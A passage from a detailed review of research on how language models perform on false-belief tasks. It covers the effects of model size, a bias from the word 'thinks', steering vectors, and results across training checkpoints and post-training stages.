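The researchers then tested which features of the models predicted their accuracy. Size, amount of training text and post-training together accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between models, but only size had a significant effect. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points. The trend is loose, since OLMo 2 13B did better than OLMo 2 32B and every model of around 70 billion parameters. It would be risky to extrapolate that a model ten times larger than the best one would match people.

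Post-training made no significant difference to accuracy, although Tsvilodub and colleagues had found post-trained models more accurate in their set of 48. Developers train these models to answer questions, so having to complete a sentence might put them at a disadvantage. Trott and colleagues checked this by rewriting the passages as questions in each model's usual prompt format. The post-trained models' average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 62 per cent, but the best models did not improve.

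The number of tokens in a model's training data had no significant effect either. This is only weak evidence against the frequency explanation, even though a larger training set should contain more stories about what people believe. Models in one family usually share a training recipe, so the amount of text varies mainly between families, which also differ in their choice of text and in their design. The total also doesn't show how much of the text was about mental states. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) avoids most of the first problem by comparing saved copies of the same model from different points in its training, using Pythia and OLMo 2.

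Sixteen of the 41 models are versions of OLMo 2, and models from the same family tended to give similar answers. The 34 per cent figure therefore describes this sample and, as the researchers caution, isn't an estimate for open models in general.

### The distributional baseline

People and models might respond to the same features of a story, with the models making noisier choices, so a gap in accuracy doesn't by itself show that people use information the models lack. The researchers therefore used a distributional baseline, where "distributional" refers to statistics about which words occur together. This method measures how much of people's behaviour a model's predictions can't explain.

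First, they fit a regression that predicts whether a person will name the first place, using the model's log odds for the passage that person read. In outline:

logit P(person names the first place) = a + b × (model's log odds)

The logit is the log odds of the person's answer, and the regression chooses a and b to fit the human answers as well as possible. The researchers then add what the character saw as a second predictor:

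logit P(person names the first place) = a + b × (model's log odds) + c × (character saw the move)

The last term is 1 if the character saw the move and 0 otherwise. Both regressions also include the wording of the last sentence and the order of mentions. If the model's log odds contained all the information about the character's knowledge that affects people's answers, the second regression would fit no better than the first.

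Suppose a model gives the same log odds, 0.5, to a false belief passage about Sean's book and a true belief passage about David, who watches Marta move his wine from the garage to the fridge. The first regression predicts that about the same share of people will name the first place in both. If 85 per cent of people do so for Sean and only 20 per cent for David, what each man saw can explain the difference, but the model's log odds can't, because they are the same for both passages.

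The researchers compared the two regressions with a likelihood ratio, which would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20 if the added term had no effect. It was 30.4 for GPT-3, between 123.6 and 195.4 for the 41 open models, and between 117.6 and 174.5 for the seven extra models. So what the character saw helped predict people's answers, whichever model's log odds the regression already included. The later figures are not directly comparable with the 30.4 because the first study used a more demanding test, which let the effect of the character's knowledge vary between scenarios.

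Jones and colleagues report that GPT-3's predictions had explained little, since the corresponding figure for people fell only from 31.7 to 30.4 after controlling for GPT-3's log odds. They also used the method in EPITOME, their battery of six theory-of-mind tasks, with text-davinci-002 as the main model. Four of the tasks vary what somebody knows or believes, and in each of them that difference still affected people's answers after the researchers controlled for GPT-3's predictions.

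The result on indirect requests was almost inevitable. In this task, a character says something like "it's cold in here", which could be a request to turn on the heater. People were less likely to take it as a request if the speaker knew that the heater was broken. GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, and its log odds did not depend significantly on what the speaker knew, so its predictions could not explain the effect of the speaker's knowledge on people's answers. The method is more useful on the false belief task, where GPT-3 did respond to what the character saw.

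EPITOME also compares mental with non-mental content. One of its tasks nests mental states up to seven levels deep, and GPT-3 did no better than chance beyond five levels. It showed no such drop on stories that nested other relations equally deeply, such as who has a class with whose sister. A general difficulty with nesting therefore can't fully explain its errors, though the two kinds of story also differ in wording.

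### Whether language statistics are enough

Trott and colleagues concluded from the first study that exposure to language statistics cannot fully explain how people do the task, "at least insofar as those statistics are reflected in GPT-3". The qualification matters because a model's score sets only a lower limit on what a learner can get from text. Another design or a larger model might extract more from the same text, so the failure of 41 models to account fully for people's answers doesn't show that text is insufficient, although a single success would have shown that it can be enough.

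The distributional baseline is also a harder test than it may appear, because a leftover effect of what the character saw can come from irrelevant variation in a model's log odds as well as from weak sensitivity to what characters know. Suppose a model gets all 192 passages right, but by a wider margin in some because one location is a likelier place for the object, as "fridge" may be a likelier place for wine than "garage". Suppose also that people get every passage right 83 per cent of the time. A regression on the model's log odds would predict near agreement among people on some passages and an even split on others. Adding what the character saw would then improve the fit, even though the model is more accurate than people.

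The accuracy figures independently show that the models were less sensitive than people here. Half the passages are true belief versions, so an accuracy of 74.5 per cent means that the best model named the first place 49 percentage points more often when the character had missed the move. For people the difference was about 65 points. By contrast, the effect on people of using "thinks" in the last sentence falls in the middle of the range for the models.

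Trott and colleagues also measured how closely the models' log odds followed people's answers across passages. The best model accounted for 26 per cent of the variation. That is low, but there were only about three human answers per passage (613 answers over 192 passages), so the human figures are noisy and no model could have accounted for all of the variation.

The sample leaves out the strongest closed models, and the researchers accept that these might do better. Other evidence suggests that some would. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored about 0.25 higher than human participants on tasks about inducing false beliefs in others through planned actions, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.21 lower. De Haan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement on theory-of-mind tests since 2023 to models becoming more powerful in general. The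 74.5 per cent figure should therefore not be read as a ceiling for language models.

Even if a closed model matched people on the 192 passages, nobody outside the company could tell how much of its success came from ordinary text. Developers post-train these models, may add hidden instructions or outside tools, and rarely disclose the details. The passages have been public since the first study, so they may also have been in the model's training data. The same is true of the newer open models, but exposure would tend to raise their scores, and they still fell short of people.

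A much stronger base model with published training data would probably be the most informative addition. Even that would leave the problem of explaining how children learn from far less language. By age ten, a child has heard or read perhaps 30 to 110 million words, whereas GPT-3's training text ran to more than 200 billion, about 2,000 times as many. A model that needs this much text to match adults does not show that a child could learn the same thing from language alone. However, model size mattered in both studies, and the human neocortex has roughly 850 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters. Trott and colleagues note that a much larger learner might need less text, though they consider comparing synapses with parameters problematic.

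"Language statistics" is also a much broader term in these studies than "frequency" is in the frequency explanation. The researchers use a model's output probability to stand for whatever a learner can extract from text. That probability depends on the learner as well as the text, and it is not a count. The nine Pythia models, for example, learned from the same collection of text but differ in size, so differences in their answers can't come from how much mental-state text the collection contains. A model that had developed a dedicated mechanism for tracking beliefs, entirely through predicting text, would also count as a product of language statistics. The 41-model study can therefore help decide whether people need something besides language, but it helps much less to distinguish the three explanations of how a model succeeds. Neither study measured the amount of mental-state text in any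 model's training data, although the developers of Pythia and OLMo 2 have made theirs public.

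## The effect of the word "thinks"

Each of the 192 passages ends with one of two kinds of sentence, which Trott and colleagues illustrate with "John thinks the book is in the..." and "John looks for the book in the...". In the actual passages, the second kind uses the wording "goes to get the book from the". The right word is the same for both kinds, because John will look where he thinks the book is.

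In their first study, Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3's answers depended heavily on whether the sentence it had to complete used "thinks" or "goes to get". GPT-3 favoured the first place, where the character had put the object, after "thinks", and the second place, where the object really was, after "goes to get". Changing "thinks" to "goes to get" lowered the log odds of the first place by 2.93, dividing the odds by about 19 (e^2.93 ≈ 19). Since the first place is the right answer only when the character's belief is false, "thinks" made GPT-3 more likely to be right about false beliefs and less likely to be right about true ones. What the character had seen affected GPT-3's answers after both wordings, but more strongly after "goes to get".

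### The crossover in 17 open models

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same pattern in 17 open models. Their regression predicted whether a model would answer correctly, so the log odds here compare a right answer with a wrong one, not one place with the other. The effect of the wording differed between true and false belief stories by 2.07 in log odds (95 per cent interval 1.70 to 2.46). They call this a crossover because the wording that helps with one kind of story hurts with the other.

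The same regression gives a figure of −1.11 for the change from "thinks" to "goes to get". Kouwenhoven and colleagues present this as a general cost of the second wording. The numbers fit together better if it is the cost in false belief stories only, because the second wording is supposed to help in the others:

False belief stories: −1.11

True belief stories: −1.11 + 2.07 = +0.96

On this reading, "goes to get" cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third when the belief is false and multiplies them by about 2.6 when it is true. These nearly equal and opposite effects are what would happen if "thinks" raised the log odds of the first place by about 1, whatever the character had seen. The crossover is probably the same bias that GPT-3 showed, scored as right and wrong answers, rather than a separate finding.

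The scores of the OLMo 2 base models show how much this bias can distort a test. Each score covers 48 passages and comes from the end of the model's main training run.

| Story and last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
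| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

When the question used "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model was 94 per cent accurate on the false belief stories, well above the 83 per cent that people scored on the whole set. But it also named the first place in 81 per cent of the true belief stories, where that answer is wrong, so what the character had seen changed its answers by only about 13 percentage points. After "goes to get", it named the first place in 54 per cent of the false belief stories and 10 per cent of the true belief ones, a difference of 44 points. This model was therefore much more sensitive to what characters had seen when the question didn't mention thinking. The 32-billion-parameter model had the same pattern, with differences of 33 points after "thinks" and 58 after "goes to get". The 7-billion-parameter model had the opposite pattern, because after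 "goes to get" it almost always named the object's real location.

The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 64 per cent correct over the four rows, against 74.5 per cent in the study of 41 models. The gap is not necessarily an error, because the two teams computed word probabilities differently and the released model had an extra stage of training. It suggests that these scores depend on details of the method as well as on the model.

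The bias does not seem to shrink as models get larger. Among the 17 models, larger ones were more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, while the wording had about the same effect at every size. Among the 41 models, the wording had a stronger effect on larger ones.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning versions

Later training changed the effect, and the direction depended on the kind of training. Instruction-tuned models were somewhat more accurate overall than base models, by 0.33 in log odds, and "goes to get" reduced their accuracy less in false belief stories. The reduction was smaller by 0.37, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.72. If the base models' loss is 1.11, the instruction-tuned models' loss is about 0.74.

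Reasoning models also improved overall, by 0.74, but their loss from "goes to get" in false belief stories was larger by 1.09 (interval 0.24 to 1.93). Their total loss was about 2.20, which cuts the odds of a correct answer to a ninth. Their performance on true beliefs also fell. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that reasoning training specialises models for false belief stories with "thinks" and makes them worse at the other combinations.

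This seems plausible but rests on little evidence. The reasoning versions came from only two families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, and the intervals are wide. The researchers also scored the probability of the next word straight after the passage, so these models could not write out any reasoning. The result therefore shows only the training's effect on the models' immediate answers. It does agree with o3-mini's tendency to attribute false beliefs more often when it reasoned for longer.

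### Why "thinks" suggests that a belief is false

Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain the bias by comparing "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" with "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store". "Knows" is a factive verb, so a speaker who uses it takes for granted that Bo went. "Thinks" is non-factive, so the second sentence can be true whether or not Bo went.

A listener can nevertheless learn something from the choice of verb. A speaker who was sure that Bo had gone, and that Alex was aware of it, would normally have said "knows", because it conveys more. Since the speaker said "thinks", he or she probably either isn't sure that Bo went or believes that he didn't. Linguists call this an anti-presupposition. This hint isn't part of the verb's meaning, since a speaker can add "and he's right" without contradiction.

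When Sean has watched Anna move the book from the box to the basket, the narrator, who knows where the book is, would naturally say that Sean knows it is in the basket. "Sean thinks the book is in the" is slightly odd there, and a reader may take "thinks" as a sign that Sean is mistaken. The box is the only other place mentioned, so the reader's most likely guess is "box", which is wrong. When Sean missed the move, the same hint fits the rest of the story and makes the right answer, "box", easier to find.

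A language model could learn the association from text. If people mostly write "X thinks" when X may be wrong, a model that predicts their words will tend to predict something untrue after "thinks". As Trott and colleagues point out, this works only if the model has also learned to represent how likely the statement is to be true. Otherwise it could not distinguish which of the two places makes the statement untrue.

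### People show the same bias

Trott and colleagues noticed the effect in GPT-3 before they looked for it in people. They went back to the 613 human answers from the first study and found that people also named the first place more often after "thinks" than after "goes to get". Changing "thinks" to "goes to get" lowered the log odds of naming the first place by 1.02, so the odds were about 2.8 times as high with "thinks".

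To compare people with models, the researchers converted each model's log odds into a choice between the two places and ran a matching regression on every model. The human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the 41 models. The models' median effect was −1.08, with a range from −11.67 to 1.5. The −11.67 probably belongs to a model whose answers depended almost entirely on the wording, since this kind of regression gives very large estimates when one wording nearly always produces the same answer. The positive value means that at least one model had the opposite bias. All seven of the larger models run on a hosted service had the usual bias.

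What Sean saw affected people more than it affected any of the models. Trott and colleagues therefore conclude that language statistics could in principle account for people's response to "thinks", but not for the full extent of their response to what Sean saw. They suggest that the response to "thinks" reflects a convention about the word, which can be learned directly from text. Responding to what Sean saw may require a situation model, a running representation of who is where and what each person has witnessed, and that may be harder to learn from text.

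The match in size makes it harder to treat the bias as a defect unique to machines, but it doesn't show that people acquired the bias in the same way. The models also vary so widely that many possible human results would have fallen within their range. Adults also find the true belief passages slightly harder than the false belief ones, the reverse of the pattern in young children, and this difference is much larger in models.

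The two wordings also differ in what they imply about the book's location. "Goes to get the book from the basket" suggests that the book is in the basket, because one can't get a book from a place where it isn't. For both people and models, some of the effect may therefore come from "goes to get" favouring the real location, rather than from "thinks". "Looks for the book in the" would be a fairer comparison, since people often look for things in the wrong place.

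The prepositions could matter too. In one version of David's story, he "stores the wine in the garage and grabs a drink from the fridge", and Marta then moves the wine "out of the garage and into the fridge". A model that copied whichever place followed the same preposition earlier would answer "garage" after "thinks the wine is in the" and "fridge" after "goes to get the wine from the". Copying can't easily explain the whole effect, because other stories lack this pattern. In Sean's story, "from the" comes before both the basket and the box, and a story about a man's keys uses "in the" for both places. But neither study separates copying from the effect of the verb.

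### How steering works

The evidence so far links a change in wording to a change in answers. Steering tests whether a particular pattern inside the model can produce the same change in answers without a change in wording.

The experimenter collects pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as the last sentence, and records the model's activation on each text at a chosen layer and position. The experimenter then subtracts one activation from the other within each pair and averages the results to get a single list of numbers, the steering vector. Averaging should cancel most of what varies from story to story, such as books and wine, and leave what the pairs have in common.

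The experimenter then gives the model a new text and adds the vector to its activation at that layer. All the later layers work from the altered numbers. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (3.0, 1.0) after "thinks" and (1.0, 1.5) after "goes to get". The steering vector is the difference:

(3.0, 1.0) − (1.0, 1.5) = (2.0, −0.5)

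If a new passage ending in "goes to get" produces the activation (0.8, 2.0), adding the vector moves it to (2.8, 1.5), closer to a typical activation after "thinks". Subtracting the vector from the activation for a passage ending in "thinks" does the reverse. A multiplier sets the strength, where 1 adds the vector at full size and −1 subtracts it. If the vector carries the effect of the wording, these changes should shift the model's answers toward those it gives for the other wording.

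### The "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues applied this method to the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, which they chose because its answers depended so strongly on the wording. They recorded activations at the last token of each passage, in layers 8 to 16, and subtracted those for "goes to get" from those for "thinks". For each of the 12 scenarios they built the vector from the other 11, so that it could not contain anything specific to the story under test. They then added or subtracted it at full strength. It worked best in layers 10 to 12, with these effects on accuracy:

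| Story and last sentence | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | Higher | Lower |
| False belief, "thinks" | Lower | Lower |
| True belief, "goes to get" | Lower | Higher |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | Higher |

Adding the vector should favour the first place and subtracting it should favour the second. Six of the eight results fit this prediction. Adding it to true belief stories with "thinks" made little difference, perhaps because the word was already having its full effect. The one clear exception is that accuracy fell when the researchers added the vector to false belief stories with "thinks". The model was already close to perfect on these stories, so its score could hardly rise, and the researchers suggest that the redundant addition disrupted the model. They plot the sizes of the changes but do not give the numbers.

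The abstract calls the vector "the causal driver of observed FBT behaviour", where FBT is the false belief test. The experiment supports some kind of causal claim, because changing the activations changed the answers. Adding the vector and subtracting it had opposite effects on both kinds of story that end in "goes to get", whereas general damage to the model would tend to lower accuracy either way.

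It is much less certain that the vector represents thinking. It contains every consistent difference between the two wordings of the last sentence, including "in" versus "from" and a statement about where something is versus an action. It may also contain part of the answer. This model gives different locations for the two wordings, so by the middle layers the activation at the last token may already favour the object's old or new location. A vector that meant only "name the place the object has left" would produce much the same table. Building the vector from the other 11 scenarios does not rule this out, because an object moves from one place to another in all 12.

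As a further control, a random vector of the same length would show how much adding any vector of that size changes the answers. Vectors built from "knows", "believes" or "says" would show whether the effect belongs to "thinks", to non-factive verbs in general or to any report of what somebody has in mind. Steering the model while asking where the book really is would show whether the vector affects only answers about Sean. Kouwenhoven and colleagues mention other verbs and factual questions as future work. They tried the method on only one model, which they chose because its bias was unusually strong.

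It would be safer to call the vector a cause of the difference between the two wordings in one model. The word "the" in "the causal driver" is too strong, because what the character saw also affects many models' answers within each wording, and the experiment did not address that effect. The paper's discussion makes a weaker claim than its abstract, which is only that information in the verb can influence the answers rather strongly.

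### A habit or an understanding of how people use "thinks"

The bias may come from surface patterns in the training text. That text contains many sentences in which "thinks" introduces a mistake, and stories like Sally and Anne are an extreme case. A passage that resembles such a story and ends in "thinks" may lead the model to give the outdated location, even when the passage states that Sean watched the book move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues interpret the OLMo 2 results this way. They searched the published training data for the test passages and found none, so the models had probably not learned the answers from the test itself. On this reading, part of the models' success on false-belief questions comes from the verb, as the frequency explanation would predict.

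The other reading is that the models have learned something correct about English. People choose "thinks" over "knows" for a reason, and a reader who ignored the choice would miss information. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say the crossover does not imply that the models lack genuine reasoning about minds, because the hint from the verb could interact with such reasoning. The human data also support this reading, since people who had followed the plot well enough to answer both control questions showed the same tendency.

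Both readings are probably right to some extent. The word "thinks" does hint that a belief is false, but it should count for less than a direct statement that Sean watched the move, and people mostly treat it that way. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave the hint too much weight, following it in four out of five true belief stories. This habit can't be a simple link between two words, because the passages vary the order in which they mention the two places, and copying from the prepositions would work in only some of the stories. The model probably needs some record of which location is out of date, and it could use the same kind of record equally well for stories about an outdated photograph.

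Changing what the speaker knows would help to separate the two readings. The story could end with a friend who doesn't know where the book is saying, "Sean thinks the book is in the". Here "thinks" would no longer suggest that Sean is wrong, because the friend doesn't know whether he is right. A model that has learned why people say "thinks" should then lose most of its bias, while a model that responds to the word itself should keep it.

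## When false-belief success appears during training

OLMo 2 and Pythia have public checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can therefore test a model on the same 192 passages at many points in its training. If answering questions about beliefs depends on a simpler ability, that ability should appear first.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, by Pamela Rivière, Cameron Jones and Sean Trott, follows seven models in this way. Four are Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens. The other three are OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose main training run covered 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens. The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size, and the smallest OLMo 2 model did little better. Only the two larger OLMo 2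 models improved, and they did so towards the end of the run.

### Size and amount of text together

The researchers combined the checkpoints in one regression. In outline:

logit P(correct) = a + b × size + c × tokens + d × (size × tokens)

Size and tokens are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and further terms cover the features of the story. The d term lets the effect of extra text vary with model size. One more standard deviation of text adds c to the log-odds of a correct answer for a model of average size, and c + d for a model one standard deviation larger. The estimate of d was 0.07, with a standard error of 0.008, so larger models gained more from extra text. The difference is small, since adding 0.07 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by only about 1.07. It may be small because the regression includes many early checkpoints, at which no model could do the task.

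Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in design and training text, so the amount of text may not be the only reason their results differ. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who tracked OLMo 2 separately, found that it took at least 300 billion tokens to score consistently above chance. Pythia's training ends at about that point, so training may have stopped too early for the larger Pythia models.

Kouwenhoven's scores also extend the trend to a model that Rivière and colleagues did not test. Averaged over both kinds of story and both wordings, accuracy at the end of the main training run was 52 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 57 for the 7-billion, 64 for the 13-billion and 73 for the 32-billion. The two smallest models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so that can't explain the difference between them, although five points on 192 passages could be noise. The two largest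 had more training text as well as more parameters.

The two studies disagree somewhat about how late the improvement comes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues put the first above-chance results about an eighth of the way through training, which is not very late. Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints logarithmically, so relatively few cover the later part of the run. When Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy also varied considerably from one to the next, so a jump between two widely spaced checkpoints may be less sudden than it looks.

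Late checkpoints have seen more text than early ones, but they have also been trained at lower learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each batch of text changes the model. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that it fell during the run, ending at a tenth of its peak for the 13-billion-parameter model. Some of the late gains could come from these smaller adjustments. Some evidence against this comes from mid-training, a shorter stage after the main run in which the learning rate fell to zero. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear change in false-belief performance over this stage.

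### What a score at chance can hide

Pythia's overall score looks like random guessing, but the larger Pythia models tended to name the object's real location. The accuracy figures that Rivière and colleagues report imply that the models named the first location, where the character had put the object, at the following rates. These rates are averages over all of training, not final scores.

| Model | "Thinks", character missed the move | "Thinks", character saw it | "Goes to get", character missed the move | "Goes to get", character saw it |
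|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 52.0% | 52.2% | 46.2% | 42.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 42.5% | 42.7% | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 39.9% | 39.8% | 28.8% | 31.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 51.9% | 48.4% | 41.6% | 45.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 61.8% | 46.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67.5% | 49.7% | 29.5% | 21.9% |

After "thinks", Pythia 12B named the object's original location in 40 per cent of passages, whether or not the character had seen the move. After "goes to get", it did so about 10 percentage points less often. The wording affected its answers, but what the character saw had almost no effect. A model can evidently respond to "thinks", or at least to the difference between the two sentences, without a record of who saw what.

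In OLMo 2 13B, the wording began to have a strong effect only late in the main training run. At about the same time, the model's accuracy fell below chance on true belief passages with "thinks" and rose above chance on false belief passages with "goes to get". In both cases the model chose the first place more often, so part of its late success on false beliefs may come from a new preference for that answer.

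A general preference for the first place can't be the whole explanation, though. After "goes to get", this model named the first place in 30 per cent of false belief passages and 22 per cent of true belief ones, averaged over training. At the end of the run, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found 54 and 10 per cent. Their method was slightly different, so the comparison is rough, but a general preference would have raised both figures.

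Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used a stricter score, which gives credit only when a model answers correctly with both wordings of the same story. On this score, performance on true and false beliefs diverged during the main pretraining run, before any training to follow instructions. The smaller models ended up better at true beliefs and the larger ones at false beliefs.

### Syntax comes much earlier

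Grammar is one simpler ability that models may learn before they succeed on false-belief tasks. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured it with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers used 100 pairs for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in the set.

OLMo 2 passed 80 per cent on BLiMP within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to perform above chance on false-belief tasks. The paper's main text gives these points as 0.05 and 12.5 per cent of the training data and describes the second as 25 times the first. That ratio is correct if 0.05 is a typo for 0.5, which would be about 20 billion tokens. With either set of figures, the gap is at least twelvefold. It would be wider if both tests used the same standard, because 80 per cent on BLiMP is a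 much higher threshold than anything above 50 per cent on false-belief tasks.

The model's grammar also stayed stable once learned, whereas its false-belief scores fluctuated and in some conditions got worse, so false-belief success is probably not just a by-product of good grammar. It is harder to tell whether grammar is necessary for that success, because language models learn almost everything else after basic grammar.

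### Questions about the facts of the story

Rivière and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding four factual questions to each of the 192 passages, for a total of 768 items. In one story, John puts a shovel in a toolbox and somebody else moves it to a van. The model had to complete four sentences, giving the shovel's first location, its final location, the person who put it in the toolbox and the person who moved it. The alternative to the correct answer was the other location or the other person. None of the questions requires the model to consider what anybody believes.

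In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on questions about facts generally rose earlier than accuracy on questions about beliefs, and ended higher. The result is clearest for the two location questions. A model that always named the same place would get one right and the other wrong, so success on both suggests that the model distinguished the old location from the new one.

On the questions about people, the model could identify who had moved the shovel but did badly when asked who had first put it in the toolbox, because it tended to name the mover in both cases. This bias persisted throughout training. It also appeared at the final checkpoint when the researchers reworded the questions to differ only in the location, so the difference between "put" and "moved" did not cause it. A fixed preference for naming the mover would explain both the correct and the incorrect answers, so neither shows that the model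 had recorded who did what, though Rivière and colleagues find it striking that the model could identify the mover.

They also argue that the failure is hard to reconcile with false-belief success, which in principle depends on knowing who put the object in each place. This seems too strong. To predict where John will look, a reader needs to know where the shovel was when he last saw it. The answer would be the same if somebody else had put it in the toolbox while John watched.

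### The beliefs of the character who moved the object

The more damaging result comes from a small change to the original passages. In David's story, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge. The researchers replaced David's name with Marta's in the last sentence, so that it read "Marta thinks the wine is in the" or "Marta goes to get the wine from the". The right word is always "fridge", because Marta put the wine there.

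After "thinks", OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage. Of the other models, only the 14-million-parameter Pythia made this kind of error. OLMo 2 13B was also more likely to answer wrongly when David had missed the move, although the question was no longer about David. The regression coefficients, in base-2 logarithms, are 3.19 for the wording and 1.35 for what David saw. These correspond to changes in the odds by factors of about 9 (2^3.19) and 2.5 (2^1.35).

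The effect of the wording is partly understandable, because "thinks" hints at a mistake and sounds odd when Marta has just moved the wine herself. The effect of what David saw can't be explained this way. It suggests that the model had detected an outdated belief in the story without reliably attributing it to David. A mechanism for representing minds would have to track who holds which belief, and so would a general mechanism that answered correctly about both characters.

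GPT-3.5 had made a similar error with Ullman's question about Mark, who moved the cat, but that was a single story. Here the error appears across a balanced set, in a model that was among the best of 41 on the original questions. The new questions have no human comparison, so it isn't clear how often the odd wording would mislead people. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities instead of a unified ability.

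### What each stage of post-training changes

After mid-training, the OLMo 2 developers trained the models in three more stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good responses to instructions. The second was direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The third was reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could verify as correct.

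Rivière and colleagues found that these stages hardly changed the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on passages with "thinks" but markedly improved it on false belief passages with "goes to get". In the latter, neither the wording nor the object's real location indicates the right answer. They consider this condition the most diagnostic of reasoning about beliefs.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked at all four model sizes and found a less favourable pattern. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation improved false-belief accuracy somewhat, mainly in the smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter model, which started close to the maximum, gained least. True-belief accuracy mostly stayed the same, but it fell sharply in the 32-billion-parameter model, and it fell in the smallest model on passages with "goes to get".

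They had proposed that instruction training might help because it rewards a model for working out what users want, much as conversation rewards people for considering each other's point of view. But better perspective-taking should not make a model worse at true beliefs. They suggest instead that the largest model has learned the general form of false belief stories and applies it too readily.

Post-training data could have strengthened such a habit. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched about 437,000 post-training conversations, but only for exact copies of the test, so they would not have found other stories in the style of Sally and Anne.

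### What the order of learning can show

Models could say where the object was before they answered correctly about beliefs. This gives some support to the view that they work out beliefs from the events of the story, since the opposite order would have been hard to reconcile with it. But the facts might come first because they are easier. The passage states almost outright that the wine ended up in the fridge, while David's belief has to be inferred from where the wine was first and the fact that he was absent.

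Models also seem to need less capacity to track the facts of a story than to track what its characters saw. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), models with 410 million parameters match people at tracking entities in stories, even when made-up words stand for the objects. Pythia 12B, which is about 30 times larger, showed almost no sensitivity to what characters saw, although the stories and tests were different.

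Even when one skill is known to depend on another, the dependent skill may appear first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks in models from four families, including OLMo 2 and Pythia. Some tasks were designed to combine others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both adding "-ing" and writing in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts, but in 19 it appeared before one of them and in three before both.

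The models learned the tasks in a similar overall order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but only when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fixed level of accuracy. The agreement dropped substantially when they used a fraction of each model's best score instead. The choice of threshold also matters for the belief passages. OLMo 2 13B averaged 64 per cent on them, so at a threshold of 80 per cent it would never count as having learned the task.

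The order also does not show whether the mechanism is general or distinct. A model might first learn to track locations and later use the same mechanism for what David last saw, or it might develop a separate component for beliefs that takes the tracked locations as input. In both cases the facts would come first. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes something close to the first arrangement, with belief and reality sharing a slot inside the model. Testing the checkpoints on outdated photographs would be more informative, since a general mechanism should make the photograph and belief stories improve at about the same time.

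The frequency explanation also fits a late improvement, because a model has processed more stories about mistaken people by then. But it has also processed more recipes, computer code and descriptions of objects being moved. The mix of text stays roughly constant during the main run, so these amounts rise together and comparing checkpoints can't separate their effects. Walsh and colleagues list 3.71 of the 3.9 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's main training set only as web pages, so their list doesn't show how much of that text describes what somebody thinks or wants.

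## Does success follow the amount of mental-state text in training data?

The frequency argument starts with how much people write about mistaken characters. Farces, detective novels and reports of fraud all depend on someone believing something untrue. A model trained on enough of this text could learn how such stories usually continue and complete Sally's story in the same way. Models' errors also fit this account. They often give the familiar answer even when a small change to the story reverses the correct one, and many favour the object's old location after the word "thinks". For other skills, such as arithmetic, researchers have found that accuracy rises with the amount of relevant training text. If stored patterns can explain both the successes and the errors, a sceptic can reasonably doubt that a further mechanism is needed.

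### What has to be frequent

The argument is vague about what was common in the training data. It could be the test items themselves, other stories with similar plots, or just words like "thinks" and "believes", and each possibility leads to a different prediction.

| What was in the training data | What should happen if this explains success |
|---|---|
| The test items | Accuracy falls sharply on new stories, even with the same plot |
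| Stories with similar plots | Accuracy survives new names and objects but falls as the plot becomes less familiar |
| Many mental-state words | Accuracy depends on the verb in the question, and more such text helps even without stories like Sally and Anne's |

Leaked test items can't fully explain the models' success, because Trott's group and Kosinski both wrote new stories and the better models still got most of them right. But new stories protect a test less well when the model is closed, because an item may reach the developer when a researcher submits it for testing. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe "training away", in which a developer keeps updating a model on the items it failed. They therefore recommend testing open models, which stay fixed after release.

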